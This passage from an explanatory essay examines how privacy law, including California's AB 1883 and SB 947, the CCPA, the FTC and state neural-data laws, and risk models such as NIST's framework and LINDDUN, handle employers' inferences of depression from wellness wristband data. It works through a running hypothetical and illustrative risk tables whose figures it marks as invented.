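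California extended these rights to employees in 2023. Ruth would have to send her requests to her employer, because a vendor that handles data for an employer may ignore requests from individuals. The vendor must, however, help the employer answer them. The Act doesn't cover government agencies or nonprofits, so staff at a charity or public university would not have these rights.

### California's new limits on employers

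Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on 30 September 2026. One, AB 1883, prohibits employers from using AI workplace surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). It sets no effective date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

This ban is broader than the EU's, which is limited to biometric data. It would cover software that estimated Ruth's mood from her messages as well as from her pulse. It excludes "direct observation by a person", so a manager who notices that Ruth looks unhappy wouldn't violate it. This exception avoids the problem Mainz raised about neighbours who can't help drawing conclusions.

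The wording leaves two doubts about whether the law covers the wristband. The law doesn't define "emotional state", so the vendor could argue that depression is an illness, not an emotion. That argument would be harder to make about the version that flashes "stressed" on the manager's screen. The law also provides, in an awkward sentence, that it doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", which an employer of crane drivers might read as permission. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 1,000 staff as one violation, the company could owe up to $500,000, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations.

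The other law, SB 947, covers automated systems that help employers make decisions, and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It defines employee data to include information "regardless of how the information is collected, inferred, or obtained" (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It prohibits employers from using such a system to infer an employee's protected status under the state's anti-discrimination law. Mental disability is a protected status, and can include depression that limits a major part of someone's life. Using such a system to estimate that Ruth is depressed may therefore be unlawful under SB 947, even if depression does not count as an "emotional state" under AB 1883.

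SB 947 also forbids employers to use such a system to break employment or civil rights laws, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it. Its rules on human review and notice apply only to discipline and dismissal. An employer may not rely solely on software for these decisions, and a person must corroborate the result if the employer relies mainly on software. The employee must receive a notice and can ask for a description of the data used. These rules don't protect Ruth if her manager leaves her off the promotion list or the software changes her shifts. Separate regulations from the state privacy agency should cover some of these decisions. From January 2027, businesses covered by the CCPA must notify people before using technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions such as promotions and the allocation of work,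 and must often let them opt out or appeal to a person.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), the version before it in June would also have prohibited some predictive analysis of workers' behaviour, but the final text has no such general rule. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the state's chamber of commerce led the opposition and criticised the bill's definitions as too broad.

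### Federal law: lie detectors and location data

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, a federal law, restricts inference by prohibiting most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff. A polygraph records pulse, breathing and skin conductance, and its operator uses them to infer whether the person is being honest. The wristband measures two of these signals. But the Act covers only opinions about honesty, so it would not apply to an employer that used the signals to estimate depression.

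Otherwise, federal regulation of inference has depended mostly on the Federal Trade Commission's general power to act against unfair business practices. In December 2024 the FTC accused Gravy Analytics, which sells location data from mobile phones, of several such practices, including selling sensitive inferences. The company had sorted phone users into audiences by characteristics such as their medical decisions, political activities and religious views, which it inferred from where they had been. The settlement, which the FTC finalised in January 2025, restricts how the company can use and sell data about visits to sensitive places.

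The FTC's commissioners disagreed about the inference charge. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman that January, supported the action over location data that people hadn't agreed to share. He dissented from the inference charge because he thought the FTC's statute doesn't limit how a company analyses lawfully obtained data or what it infers from that data. His view is very close to Mainz's Inference Principle. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the disagreement. Under Ferguson's view, the FTC could object to the wristband scheme only if the vendor had misled staff or failed to get proper consent for the readings.

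### Neural data and how states define it

By the middle of 2025, four states had added protection for neural data to their existing privacy laws. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares the four.

| State | What the definition covers | Main limit | Would it cover the wristband readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Leaves out information "inferred from nonneural information" | Arguable for skin conductance |
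| Colorado | Measurements of either system that a device can process | Applies only to data used, or meant to be used, for identification | Probably not |
| Montana | Measurements of either system, and data captured by neurotechnology | Leaves out downstream physical effects, such as breathing rate | Probably not |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Leaves out the peripheral nerves | No |

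The laws in Colorado and Connecticut also leave out people acting as employees, and Montana's may apply only to companies that handle genetic data, because lawmakers added it to a genetic privacy statute. So these laws would do little for Ruth outside California. AB 1883, California's later law on workplace surveillance, copies the state's existing definition almost word for word.

California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural information. A headset's recording of electrical activity in Ruth's brain is neural data, but software's guess about her nervous system based on how fast she types is not, because typing speed is non-neural information. Lawmakers included this limit because nerves control nearly everything the body does, so without it, a record of someone's typing or mouse movements might count as neural data.

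Victory objects that the limit excludes information as revealing as what the law protects. A company that infers someone's emotions from heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech learns much the same as one that measures the nervous system directly, and may learn more. The published accuracy figures for depression, which are higher for watches than for brain scans, support this.

The exclusion affects only whether information counts as "neural data". Ruth's estimate is still an inference under the CCPA, and probably also sensitive personal information, because it concerns her health. The Act gives sensitive information, including neural data, extra protection only when a business uses it to infer characteristics about someone. The stricter protection for neural data therefore depends on inference, even though the Act's definition of neural data leaves out some inferred information.

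### The wristband under each law

| Law | Does it cover the estimate? | Can Ruth see the estimate? | Can she contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, as health data | Yes | Yes, but it is hard to show that a probability is wrong |
| AI Act | Probably prohibited, on the Commission's reading | No separate right under the ban | She can complain to a regulator |
| CCPA | Yes, if it forms part of a profile | Yes, through her employer | She can ask for correction and, from 2027, deletion |
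| AB 1883 (from January 2027) | Yes, if depression is an "emotional state" | No | She can complain to the Labor Commissioner |
| SB 947 (from July 2027) | Probably, if it helps her employer make decisions | Only a description of the data used, after discipline or dismissal | She can complain to the Labor Commissioner |
| FTC's unfairness power | Uncertain | No | No, since only the FTC can act |

An employee in a US state without a general privacy law would usually have none of the rights in the first five rows. Employees in most states with such laws are in a similar position, because the laws protect people as consumers.

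### The free-speech objection

In the United States, any law against drawing conclusions must be consistent with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2000 that information privacy rules amount to a right to stop other people from speaking about you. Bambauer has since argued that the First Amendment protects the creation of knowledge, including the collection and analysis of data. On this view, the vendor's estimate is an opinion about Ruth, and a state can't prohibit it, just as it can't prohibit a biographer from concluding that a subject was depressed.

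The objection gained support from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records that showed which drugs individual doctors prescribed, because drug companies used them to target their sales visits. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 and observed that creating and disseminating information is speech.

In defense of privacy law, the legal scholar Neil Richards reads *Sorrell* narrowly. The Court objected that Vermont restricted marketing by drug companies while letting many others use the same records. It suggested that a broader privacy law, such as HIPAA, might have fared better. Jack Balkin, another legal scholar, argues that companies holding people's data can owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. The state can require doctors and lawyers to keep confidences without violating their freedom of speech.

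Courts have also given less protection to commercial reports about private individuals. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a false credit report sent to five subscribers was a matter of purely private concern and deserved less protection than speech on public issues. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on selling marketing lists that TransUnion had compiled from people's credit files. The vendor's list of depressed employees, which only one employer would see, is much more like these reports than like a biography.

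These replies are strongest for laws that control what an employer does with a conclusion. Anti-discrimination law already stops a manager from acting on some beliefs but not from holding them, and a rule against using Ruth's estimate for promotions would work the same way. The objection is more serious for AB 1883, which prohibits the inference itself. California can answer that the law regulates the tools an employer may use on its staff and leaves managers free to think and say what they like about Ruth's mood. The ban on lie detectors, which has applied to private employers since 1988, is similar.

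The right to delete raises the same conflict on a smaller scale. SB 923 lets a business keep information it needs to "exercise free speech". If Ruth asked the company to delete its estimate about her, the company could claim that the estimate was its own opinion. Accepting that claim for every inference would give people almost no power to delete inferences, so a court would probably read the exception more narrowly, perhaps limiting it to journalism and public debate.

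European courts handle a similar conflict differently, by balancing rights against each other. The GDPR's preamble describes data protection as a right that is not absolute and lists freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business among the rights to weigh against it. A newspaper that inferred a minister's illness from her public appearances would have a strong free expression claim. The vendor could rely mainly on its freedom to do business, which would carry much less weight against an employee's interest in keeping her mental health private.

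## What privacy risk models miss and how they could be rebuilt

Ruth's employer will ask a lawyer about the depression estimate only if someone there has realised that the vendor could produce one. Organisations usually look for such problems with a privacy risk model, a method for listing what could go wrong for the people whose data they handle and rating how likely and how serious each problem is. Three well-known models are a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a method called LINDDUN, and the impact assessments that European law requires. An assessor can record inference risks in any of them, but can also complete any of them without considering what someone might infer from the data.

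### How the current models work

The main part of NIST's Privacy Framework, first published in 2020, is the Core, which lists desirable outcomes under five headings: identifying privacy risks, governing the organisation's response, controlling how data is processed, communicating with people about it, and protecting data from attack. An organisation chooses the outcomes that suit it, compares them with its current practice and works on the gaps.

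*NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson, 2025), a draft of the framework's second version, explains how to calculate a privacy risk. The organisation looks for "problematic data actions", which are things its systems do with data that could cause problems for people, from embarrassment to discrimination or physical harm. It then multiplies the likelihood of each by its impact. Systems can cause these problems even when they work as intended. For example, smart electricity meters can show what people do at home. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike cybersecurity, privacy has no commonly accepted risk model.

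Their definition of a data action includes generating data as well as collecting and disclosing it, so the vendor's software performs a data action when it estimates Ruth's mood. An assessor could list this as problematic, but only if they think of it.

In LINDDUN, an analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system and checks each part against seven kinds of threat, whose initials make up the name.

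| Threat | Meaning | Wristband example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Combining data to learn more about someone | The vendor matches Ruth's pulse to her meeting times |
| Identifying | Working out who someone is | A researcher recognises a volunteer from her readings |
| Non-repudiation | Leaving someone unable to deny something | A log proves that Ruth took the wristband off |
| Detecting | Discovering someone's involvement by observation | Network traffic shows that Tom has joined the scheme |
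| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing too much | The vendor sends the readings to an advertiser |
| Unawareness | Failing to inform or involve people | Staff don't know that the software estimates mood |
| Non-compliance | Breaking laws or ignoring good practice | The vendor keeps readings longer than the law allows |

The depression estimate fits under unawareness. It also fits under linking, because the software combines Ruth's readings with patterns from the volunteers. An analyst who knows that pulse readings can indicate depression will probably catch it, but one who thinks of the readings as fitness data may go through all seven threats and miss it.

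A 2026 extension adapts LINDDUN to generative AI, where the diagram shows even less. Software built to estimate depression would appear in the diagram as a separate box with an obvious purpose. If the vendor gave the readings to a general-purpose model instead, the same box could estimate depression, pregnancy or heavy drinking, depending on what someone typed into it. AI agents raise a related problem because they pass data between many tools. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft catalogue that sorts these risks into five domains and grades incidents along a six-stage chain. MLCommons, the AI engineering group behind the catalogue, plans benchmarks for 2027.

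The EU's GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, evaluate the risks and set out measures to reduce them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the organisation must consult a regulator before it starts.

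Ruth's employer would almost certainly need an assessment, since the scheme collects health data from 1,000 employees. The GDPR's preamble also mentions predicting people's health and performance at work as a source of risk, so inference has a clearer place here than in NIST's Core. But the assessor describes the processing the organisation has planned, so if the company planned a fitness scheme, the assessment will probably describe it as one.

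### Four incidents and nine controls

Landis and Kroll, in *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework*, tested the framework's first version against real incidents. They found that only one of the 100 detailed outcomes in the framework's Core mentions inference, recommending that data be processed to "limit the formulation of inferences about individuals' behavior or activities". Of the 100 outcomes, 57 match or closely resemble outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

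NIST links the outcome on inference to nine specific safeguards, called controls, from a separate catalogue. They include limiting database queries, collecting less data and removing identifying details. Landis and Kroll chose four incidents that happened before NIST published the framework. For each control, they asked whether it was relevant, whether the organisation had already applied it, and why the inference was still possible.

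A re-identification inference connects anonymised data to the people it came from. An operational inference is a separate risk that reveals a sensitive attribute of a person or an organisation, and it can do so even when nobody has re-identified a record.

Two of the incidents involved re-identification. In one, MIT and Harvard published anonymised records in 2014 of students who used their online platform, EdX. A researcher, Aloni Cohen, re-identified some of the students and showed that a prospective employer or a classmate with no special training could do the same. In the other, New York City released its 2013 taxi records after a freedom of information request. Analysts quickly undid the coding that hid drivers' licence numbers. By combining the records with public information, they also identified passengers, including a man who had visited several strip clubs.

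The other two were operational. In 2018 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' workouts, and bright running routes in the Afghan wilderness revealed military bases. The map also helped reveal a covert CIA site in Djibouti. In 1998 the owner of 59 Domino's franchises around Washington told the Washington Post that he could gauge government activity from pizza orders.

The nine controls would have helped mostly with re-identification. One recommends techniques such as differential privacy, which would probably have protected the students and taxi passengers, although other researchers found it insufficient after converting the taxi data into continuous journeys. Differential privacy would not have hidden the bases. Strava had already minimised its data by publishing only totals, and readers could still infer from jogging routes in the desert that there were bases there,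 without knowing anyone's name.

Landis and Kroll conclude that re-identification resulted largely from technical mistakes, while the operational inferences resulted from a failure to think about what others could work out. Their evidence is limited because they selected the incidents without an exhaustive search and had to guess at some of the organisations' internal practices. The study shows that the framework has gaps, but it can't show how often they matter.

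None of the four incidents is quite like Ruth's. The Strava and pizza cases exposed the secrets of armed forces and government departments, not an individual's state of mind. In three of the four, outsiders drew the conclusion from data that an organisation had published, whereas the vendor draws its own conclusion and publishes nothing. The pizza case is closest, because the owner used his own sales records. Landis and Kroll suggest that Pentagon staff collect their pizza or eat in, preferably at a branch further away, and similar advice to Ruth would be to take off the wristband.

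Their recommendations would therefore only partly help Ruth. They want NIST to link more of its existing controls to inference, including human review before an organisation releases data, and to add staff training on how inferences happen. They also want organisations to disclose in their privacy policies any intention to infer sensitive facts, the reasons for it and the reliability of their methods, which would tell Ruth what the wristband was for. This proposal borrows from Wachter and Mittelstadt.

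Another recommendation would help Ruth much less. Landis and Kroll judge that 40 of the 83 controls that mention "personally identifiable information" need to change, and they suggest at least adding the words "and other sensitive information that could lead to re-identification of individuals". Because the vendor already knows who Ruth is, a control that protected her would also have to cover information that could reveal something sensitive about a person whose name the organisation has.

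### Version 1.1 of the NIST framework

The April 2025 draft, which IAPP called "minor but significant", adds a section on AI. It warns that an AI system could reveal information about people by estimating their personal attributes. However, the Core still has only one outcome that mentions inference, and its examples are still decentralised processing and distributed architectures. These measures help an organisation avoid making inferences, so they don't suit one that has bought software to make them. Anderson and colleagues also withdrew an outcome about AI systems to keep the Core technology-neutral.

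Another, more promising outcome in the draft is that organisations should include people's privacy preferences in the design of their algorithms and check the results against those preferences. Staff who accept pulse monitoring but object to mood estimates could use this to argue against the software, if their employer had asked them about both.

The draft also measures impact in a way that works badly for secret inferences. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that impact is hard to assess because people's experiences may be subjective, so NIST's worksheets use the organisation's own costs as a guide, such as fines, lost business and damage to its reputation. If the staff never learn about the estimates, the company loses no business and suffers no scandal, so an assessor may rate the impact as low. By this measure, Target reduced the impact of its pregnancy score when it hid the baby coupons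 among other advertisements.

NIST planned to finish Privacy Framework 1.1 in 2025 (NIST, 2025) but released it on 8 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). Pogorelec's *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (2026) reports that the final text includes the warning about inference by AI, and that assessments still cover how likely a problem is and what harm it could cause. Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1* adds that NIST has moved two appendices to its website, including Appendix D, which explained the risk calculation in the draft.

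NIST is still developing the examples it announced early in 2026, which will show how organisations could achieve each outcome. It could use them to improve the guidance on inference without revising the framework, for instance by including an example about a wellness scheme that collects heart rates.

### An impact assessment for mental data

In *Mental Data Protection and the GDPR* (2022), Ienca and the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri say they think the GDPR can protect mental data adequately if the people who apply it look at how an organisation processes the data, and not only at its legal category. They therefore call for a "Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment", a version of the existing assessment designed for the risks of processing such data. Mental data is the broad category that Magee and colleagues rejected, so it includes Ruth's tweets as well as her wristband readings.

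This would require Ruth's employer to start by considering what the readings might reveal about its staff's minds, rather than just describing the scheme as fitness tracking. The drawback is that the category is so broad. Every employer has emails from which someone could infer a mood, so regulators would need a further test, perhaps whether the employer or its supplier has software that makes such inferences. A mental data assessment would also leave out equally private conclusions about the body, such as pregnancy.

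### The wristband assessed by the data held

Suppose the company's privacy officer assesses the scheme in the usual way, by listing the data, who receives it and how it might escape. She rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. (The ratings are invented.)

| Data held | Recipient | What could go wrong | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse and skin conductance of 1,000 staff | Vendor | A thief copies the readings | 2 × 2 = 4 |
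| Names and staff numbers | Vendor | The vendor emails the list to another client | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Volunteers' questionnaire answers | Vendor's researchers | Someone identifies a volunteer | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Average step counts for each depot | Employer | A manager guesses one person's count at the smallest depot | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Every risk scores 4 or lower out of 25. The officer recommends encryption, limits on access and a minimum group size for the averages, and the company goes ahead.

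Her advice is sensible, and each row is accurate. The estimate of Ruth's mood is missing because nobody has it yet when the officer fills in the table. The officer might add a row once the vendor starts storing estimates, but under "what could go wrong" she would probably write that a thief or a careless employee might leak them. The table would list Ruth's manager as a proper recipient, although he is the person Ruth most wants to keep the estimate from.

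### The wristband assessed by possible conclusions

The officer could instead start from the conclusions that someone could draw, such as that a person is depressed, stressed or pregnant. The vendor has built software to detect depression and stress. It has no plans to detect pregnancy, but it might be able to, because a woman's resting pulse usually rises when she is pregnant.

| | Ruth is depressed | Ruth is stressed now | Ruth is pregnant |
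|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data does the conclusion rest on? | Hers and the volunteers' | Hers and those of people tested in a laboratory | Hers and those of women who told the vendor they were pregnant |
| Harm if true | She can't choose whom to tell, and may lose a promotion | She may lose a project, and has to try to look calm | Her employer knows before she is ready, and may plan around her |
| Harm if false | She may lose a promotion over an illness she doesn't have | She may lose a project because she ran upstairs | She faces awkward questions, which would be cruel after a miscarriage |
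| Who would act on it? | Her manager, or the software that sets shifts | Her manager, within minutes | Whoever arranges cover for absences |
| Can she find out and contest it? | Only if someone tells her, and a doctor's opinion may not change a probability | She can see the display, but can't easily disprove it | Only if someone tells her, and a test would settle it |

The officer can fill this in without new information about the staff, but she needs answers from the vendor. If the vendor won't say whose data its model was trained on or how often the model is wrong, she can record that as a reason not to buy.

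The two assessments also lead to different safeguards. Encryption protects the readings from thieves, but doesn't stop a manager who is entitled to see the results. To limit what can be inferred about staff, the company could have the wristbands send only step counts, as Magee and colleagues' advice about local processing suggests. It could also forbid the vendor by contract to estimate anyone's mood. If it wants to help depressed staff, it could send any estimate only to the employee concerned.

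Who would act on an estimate matters as much as what harm it could do. The same software might give the same depression estimate to a counsellor, who uses it to offer Ruth an appointment, and to her manager, who uses it to choose a team leader. An assessor who rates the risk of depression estimates once, without asking who receives them, has to average two very different situations.

### Counting wrong flags

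In the earlier example, the software is right about 80% of each group, so it flags 80 depressed staff correctly and 180 other staff wrongly. An officer who uses a single score might define the problem as "the employer learns that an employee is depressed" and give it a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4, for a score of 8 out of 25. The 180 wrong flags don't affect this score, because the employer learns nothing true about those people's moods.

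A different score would count everyone the software flags. Let *a* be the harm to a depressed employee whom it flags and *b* the harm to an employee whom it flags by mistake, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The total harm is then

80 × *a* + 180 × *b*.

This is an illustration, not an established method, and the weights below are invented.

| What the employer does with the list | *a* | *b* | Harm from correct flags | Harm from wrong flags | Total |
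|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it to decide promotions | 10 | 8 | 800 | 1,440 | 2,240 |
| Offers everyone on it confidential counselling | 2 | 1 | 160 | 180 | 340 |
| Stores it unread, if an unused estimate does no harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stores it unread, if an unused estimate does some harm | 3 | 1 | 240 | 180 | 420 |

When the employer uses the list for promotions, nearly two-thirds of the harm falls on people who aren't depressed, and the single score leaves out all of the harm to them. The last two rows quantify the disagreement between Calo and Cofone about unused estimates.

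Greater accuracy also has mixed effects in this calculation. If the software correctly classified 94% of the staff who aren't depressed, the wrong flags would fall from 180 to 54, and the total for promotions would fall to 1,232. If it also caught 95 of the 100 depressed staff instead of 80, the total would rise to 1,382 because more people who are ill would be exposed. Whether greater accuracy is an improvement depends on what the employer does with the list.

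The formula is still likelihood times severity. A randomly chosen employee has an 8% chance of a correct flag and an 18% chance of a wrong one, so the expected harm is 0.08 × 10 + 0.18 × 8 = 2.24, which is the total for promotions divided by 1,000 staff. NIST could keep its calculation and still cover inference, but assessors would have to count a false conclusion as something that can go wrong and rate each use of a conclusion separately.

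The sum still leaves out the benefit to anyone the counselling helps, which the employer could fairly set against the harm. It also leaves out the 20 depressed staff the software misses, who could lose out if the company limited its counselling line to people on the list.

### Objections to assessing conclusions

An assessor can't list every possible inference. Narayanswamy and colleagues used one model of wearable data for 35 health predictions, and researchers will probably find more. Landis and Kroll cite work by Narayanan, Huey and Felten, who argue for precaution because it may be impossible to know what future re-identification methods will achieve. It may be just as impossible to know what future methods of estimating moods will achieve.

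An incomplete list can still be useful, as a list of security threats is. The officer can start with the conclusions the vendor advertises and those researchers have already drawn from the same sensors. She can also adapt one of NIST's controls, the "motivated intruder" test, in which someone tries to re-identify an organisation's anonymised data. Landis and Kroll found no sign that any organisation in their four incidents had used this test. A tester could spend a week with a sample of the volunteers' readings and report what else she could infer. She would miss inferences that depend on later discoveries, but the company could limit the damage from those by deleting raw readings after a few weeks.

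The objection that nobody can measure severity is harder to answer. Scoring a lost promotion as a 10 is a judgement, and an employer that wants the scheme has a reason to choose low numbers. Totals such as 2,240 have no meaning on their own, but comparisons between uses can hold even when people disagree a good deal about the weights. If the harm of a wrong flag in promotion decisions were 2 instead of 8, the total would be 1,160, still more than three times the total for counselling. A small change in the weights, however, reverses the comparison between counselling and an unread list. The officer could report which conclusions hold across a wide range of weights and which don't. She could also ask the staff to set the weights. The GDPR already tells organisations to seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, where appropriate.

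A model built on harms also misses wrongs that do no damage. If a manager secretly reads a correct estimate and does nothing with it, the sum of harms is zero on Calo's view, even if he has wronged Ruth. On Munch's account of privacy violations as inquiry, the vendor may have wronged all 1,000 staff by investigating their moods, including the 740 it didn't flag.

It would be better for the officer to ask, before any scoring, whether the employer should draw the conclusion at all, because if each scan were just given a small weight, a large enough benefit could outweigh the wrong. The officer can use the test of necessity and proportionality in a European impact assessment to answer this question. A company that could open a confidential counselling line to everyone would struggle to show that it needed the estimate. If it couldn't show this, the scheme should be rejected whatever its score.

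A broader model might also encourage companies to collect more data. To learn how often the software is wrong about employees, the employer would need to know which of them are depressed, and might ask all 1,000 to complete a questionnaire. To check for bias against women, it would need to record each person's sex, which is the conflict Angel and Calo described. The table of conclusions might prompt managers to look for conditions they had not considered, since the officer's version mentions pregnancy, which the vendor had no plans to detect. Companies can reduce this risk by testing on paid volunteers, using published error rates, and refusing to treat an assessment as a reason to collect anything new about staff.

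A thorough assessment may also make a bad scheme look respectable. Landis and Kroll warn that privacy impact assessments protect organisations by creating a paper trail but don't provide privacy by themselves. A longer form could make this worse if it could lead only to a list of safeguards and never to abandoning the processing, which Anderson and colleagues include among the possible responses to risk.

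### Solove's proposal to regulate by harm

Despite these difficulties, Solove thinks the law should focus more on harm. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he criticises laws that give extra protection to listed types of sensitive data, such as health information. Because ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts, he thinks nobody can tell how much protection data needs from its type alone. He wants protection to be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring the data. Protection for a pulse reading would then depend on what the vendor was doing with it and who might suffer, not on whether it counts as health data.

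Solove has since applied similar reasoning to the mind and to AI. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he argues that it isn't enough for US states to add neural data to their lists of sensitive data. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), he describes two ways inference undermines privacy law. Inferred data goes beyond what a privacy notice told people, and once companies can infer sensitive data from ordinary data, deciding which data to classify as sensitive becomes nearly impossible. He sees "no easy escape" from this, whether or not a law recognises inferences.

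One reply is that data categories are still useful, especially when lawmakers combine them with the limits on recipients that Engelmann and Nissenbaum favour. A company doesn't have to weigh anything to follow a rule that wellness vendors must not tell employers about anyone's mental health.

Solove could accept the rule about wellness vendors, because it restricts a harmful transfer of information regardless of whether the data came from a pulse, a tweet or a brain scan. But he can't easily avoid the question of who estimates the harm. If the law relied on companies' own assessments, the risk would be estimated by the vendor, which knows its software best but also has the strongest reason to understate the risk. A regulator could check the vendor's figures, but usually only after the scheme had started.

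The objections about severity and about wrongs without damage also apply to his proposal. He can weaken the second objection by defining harm broadly. He and Citron have argued that the law overlooks many privacy harms, so he might well count an estimate that nobody has read as harmful. But a broader definition makes it harder to say how large a harm is, and the proposal depends on protection in proportion to harm. A narrow definition that covered only lost jobs and money would be easier to apply, but it would miss much of what Ruth minds about the wristband.

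These problems matter less for some uses than for others. Using depression estimates to decide promotions scores badly under almost any reasonable weights, so lawmakers can prohibit it outright without requiring companies to calculate anything. Case-by-case assessment is more useful where the answer is less obvious. Suppose the vendor shows the estimate only to Ruth, on her own phone, and keeps no copy. She would have to decide how far to trust it. A correct estimate might lead her to see a doctor, but a wrong one might make her doubt her own account of how she feels.
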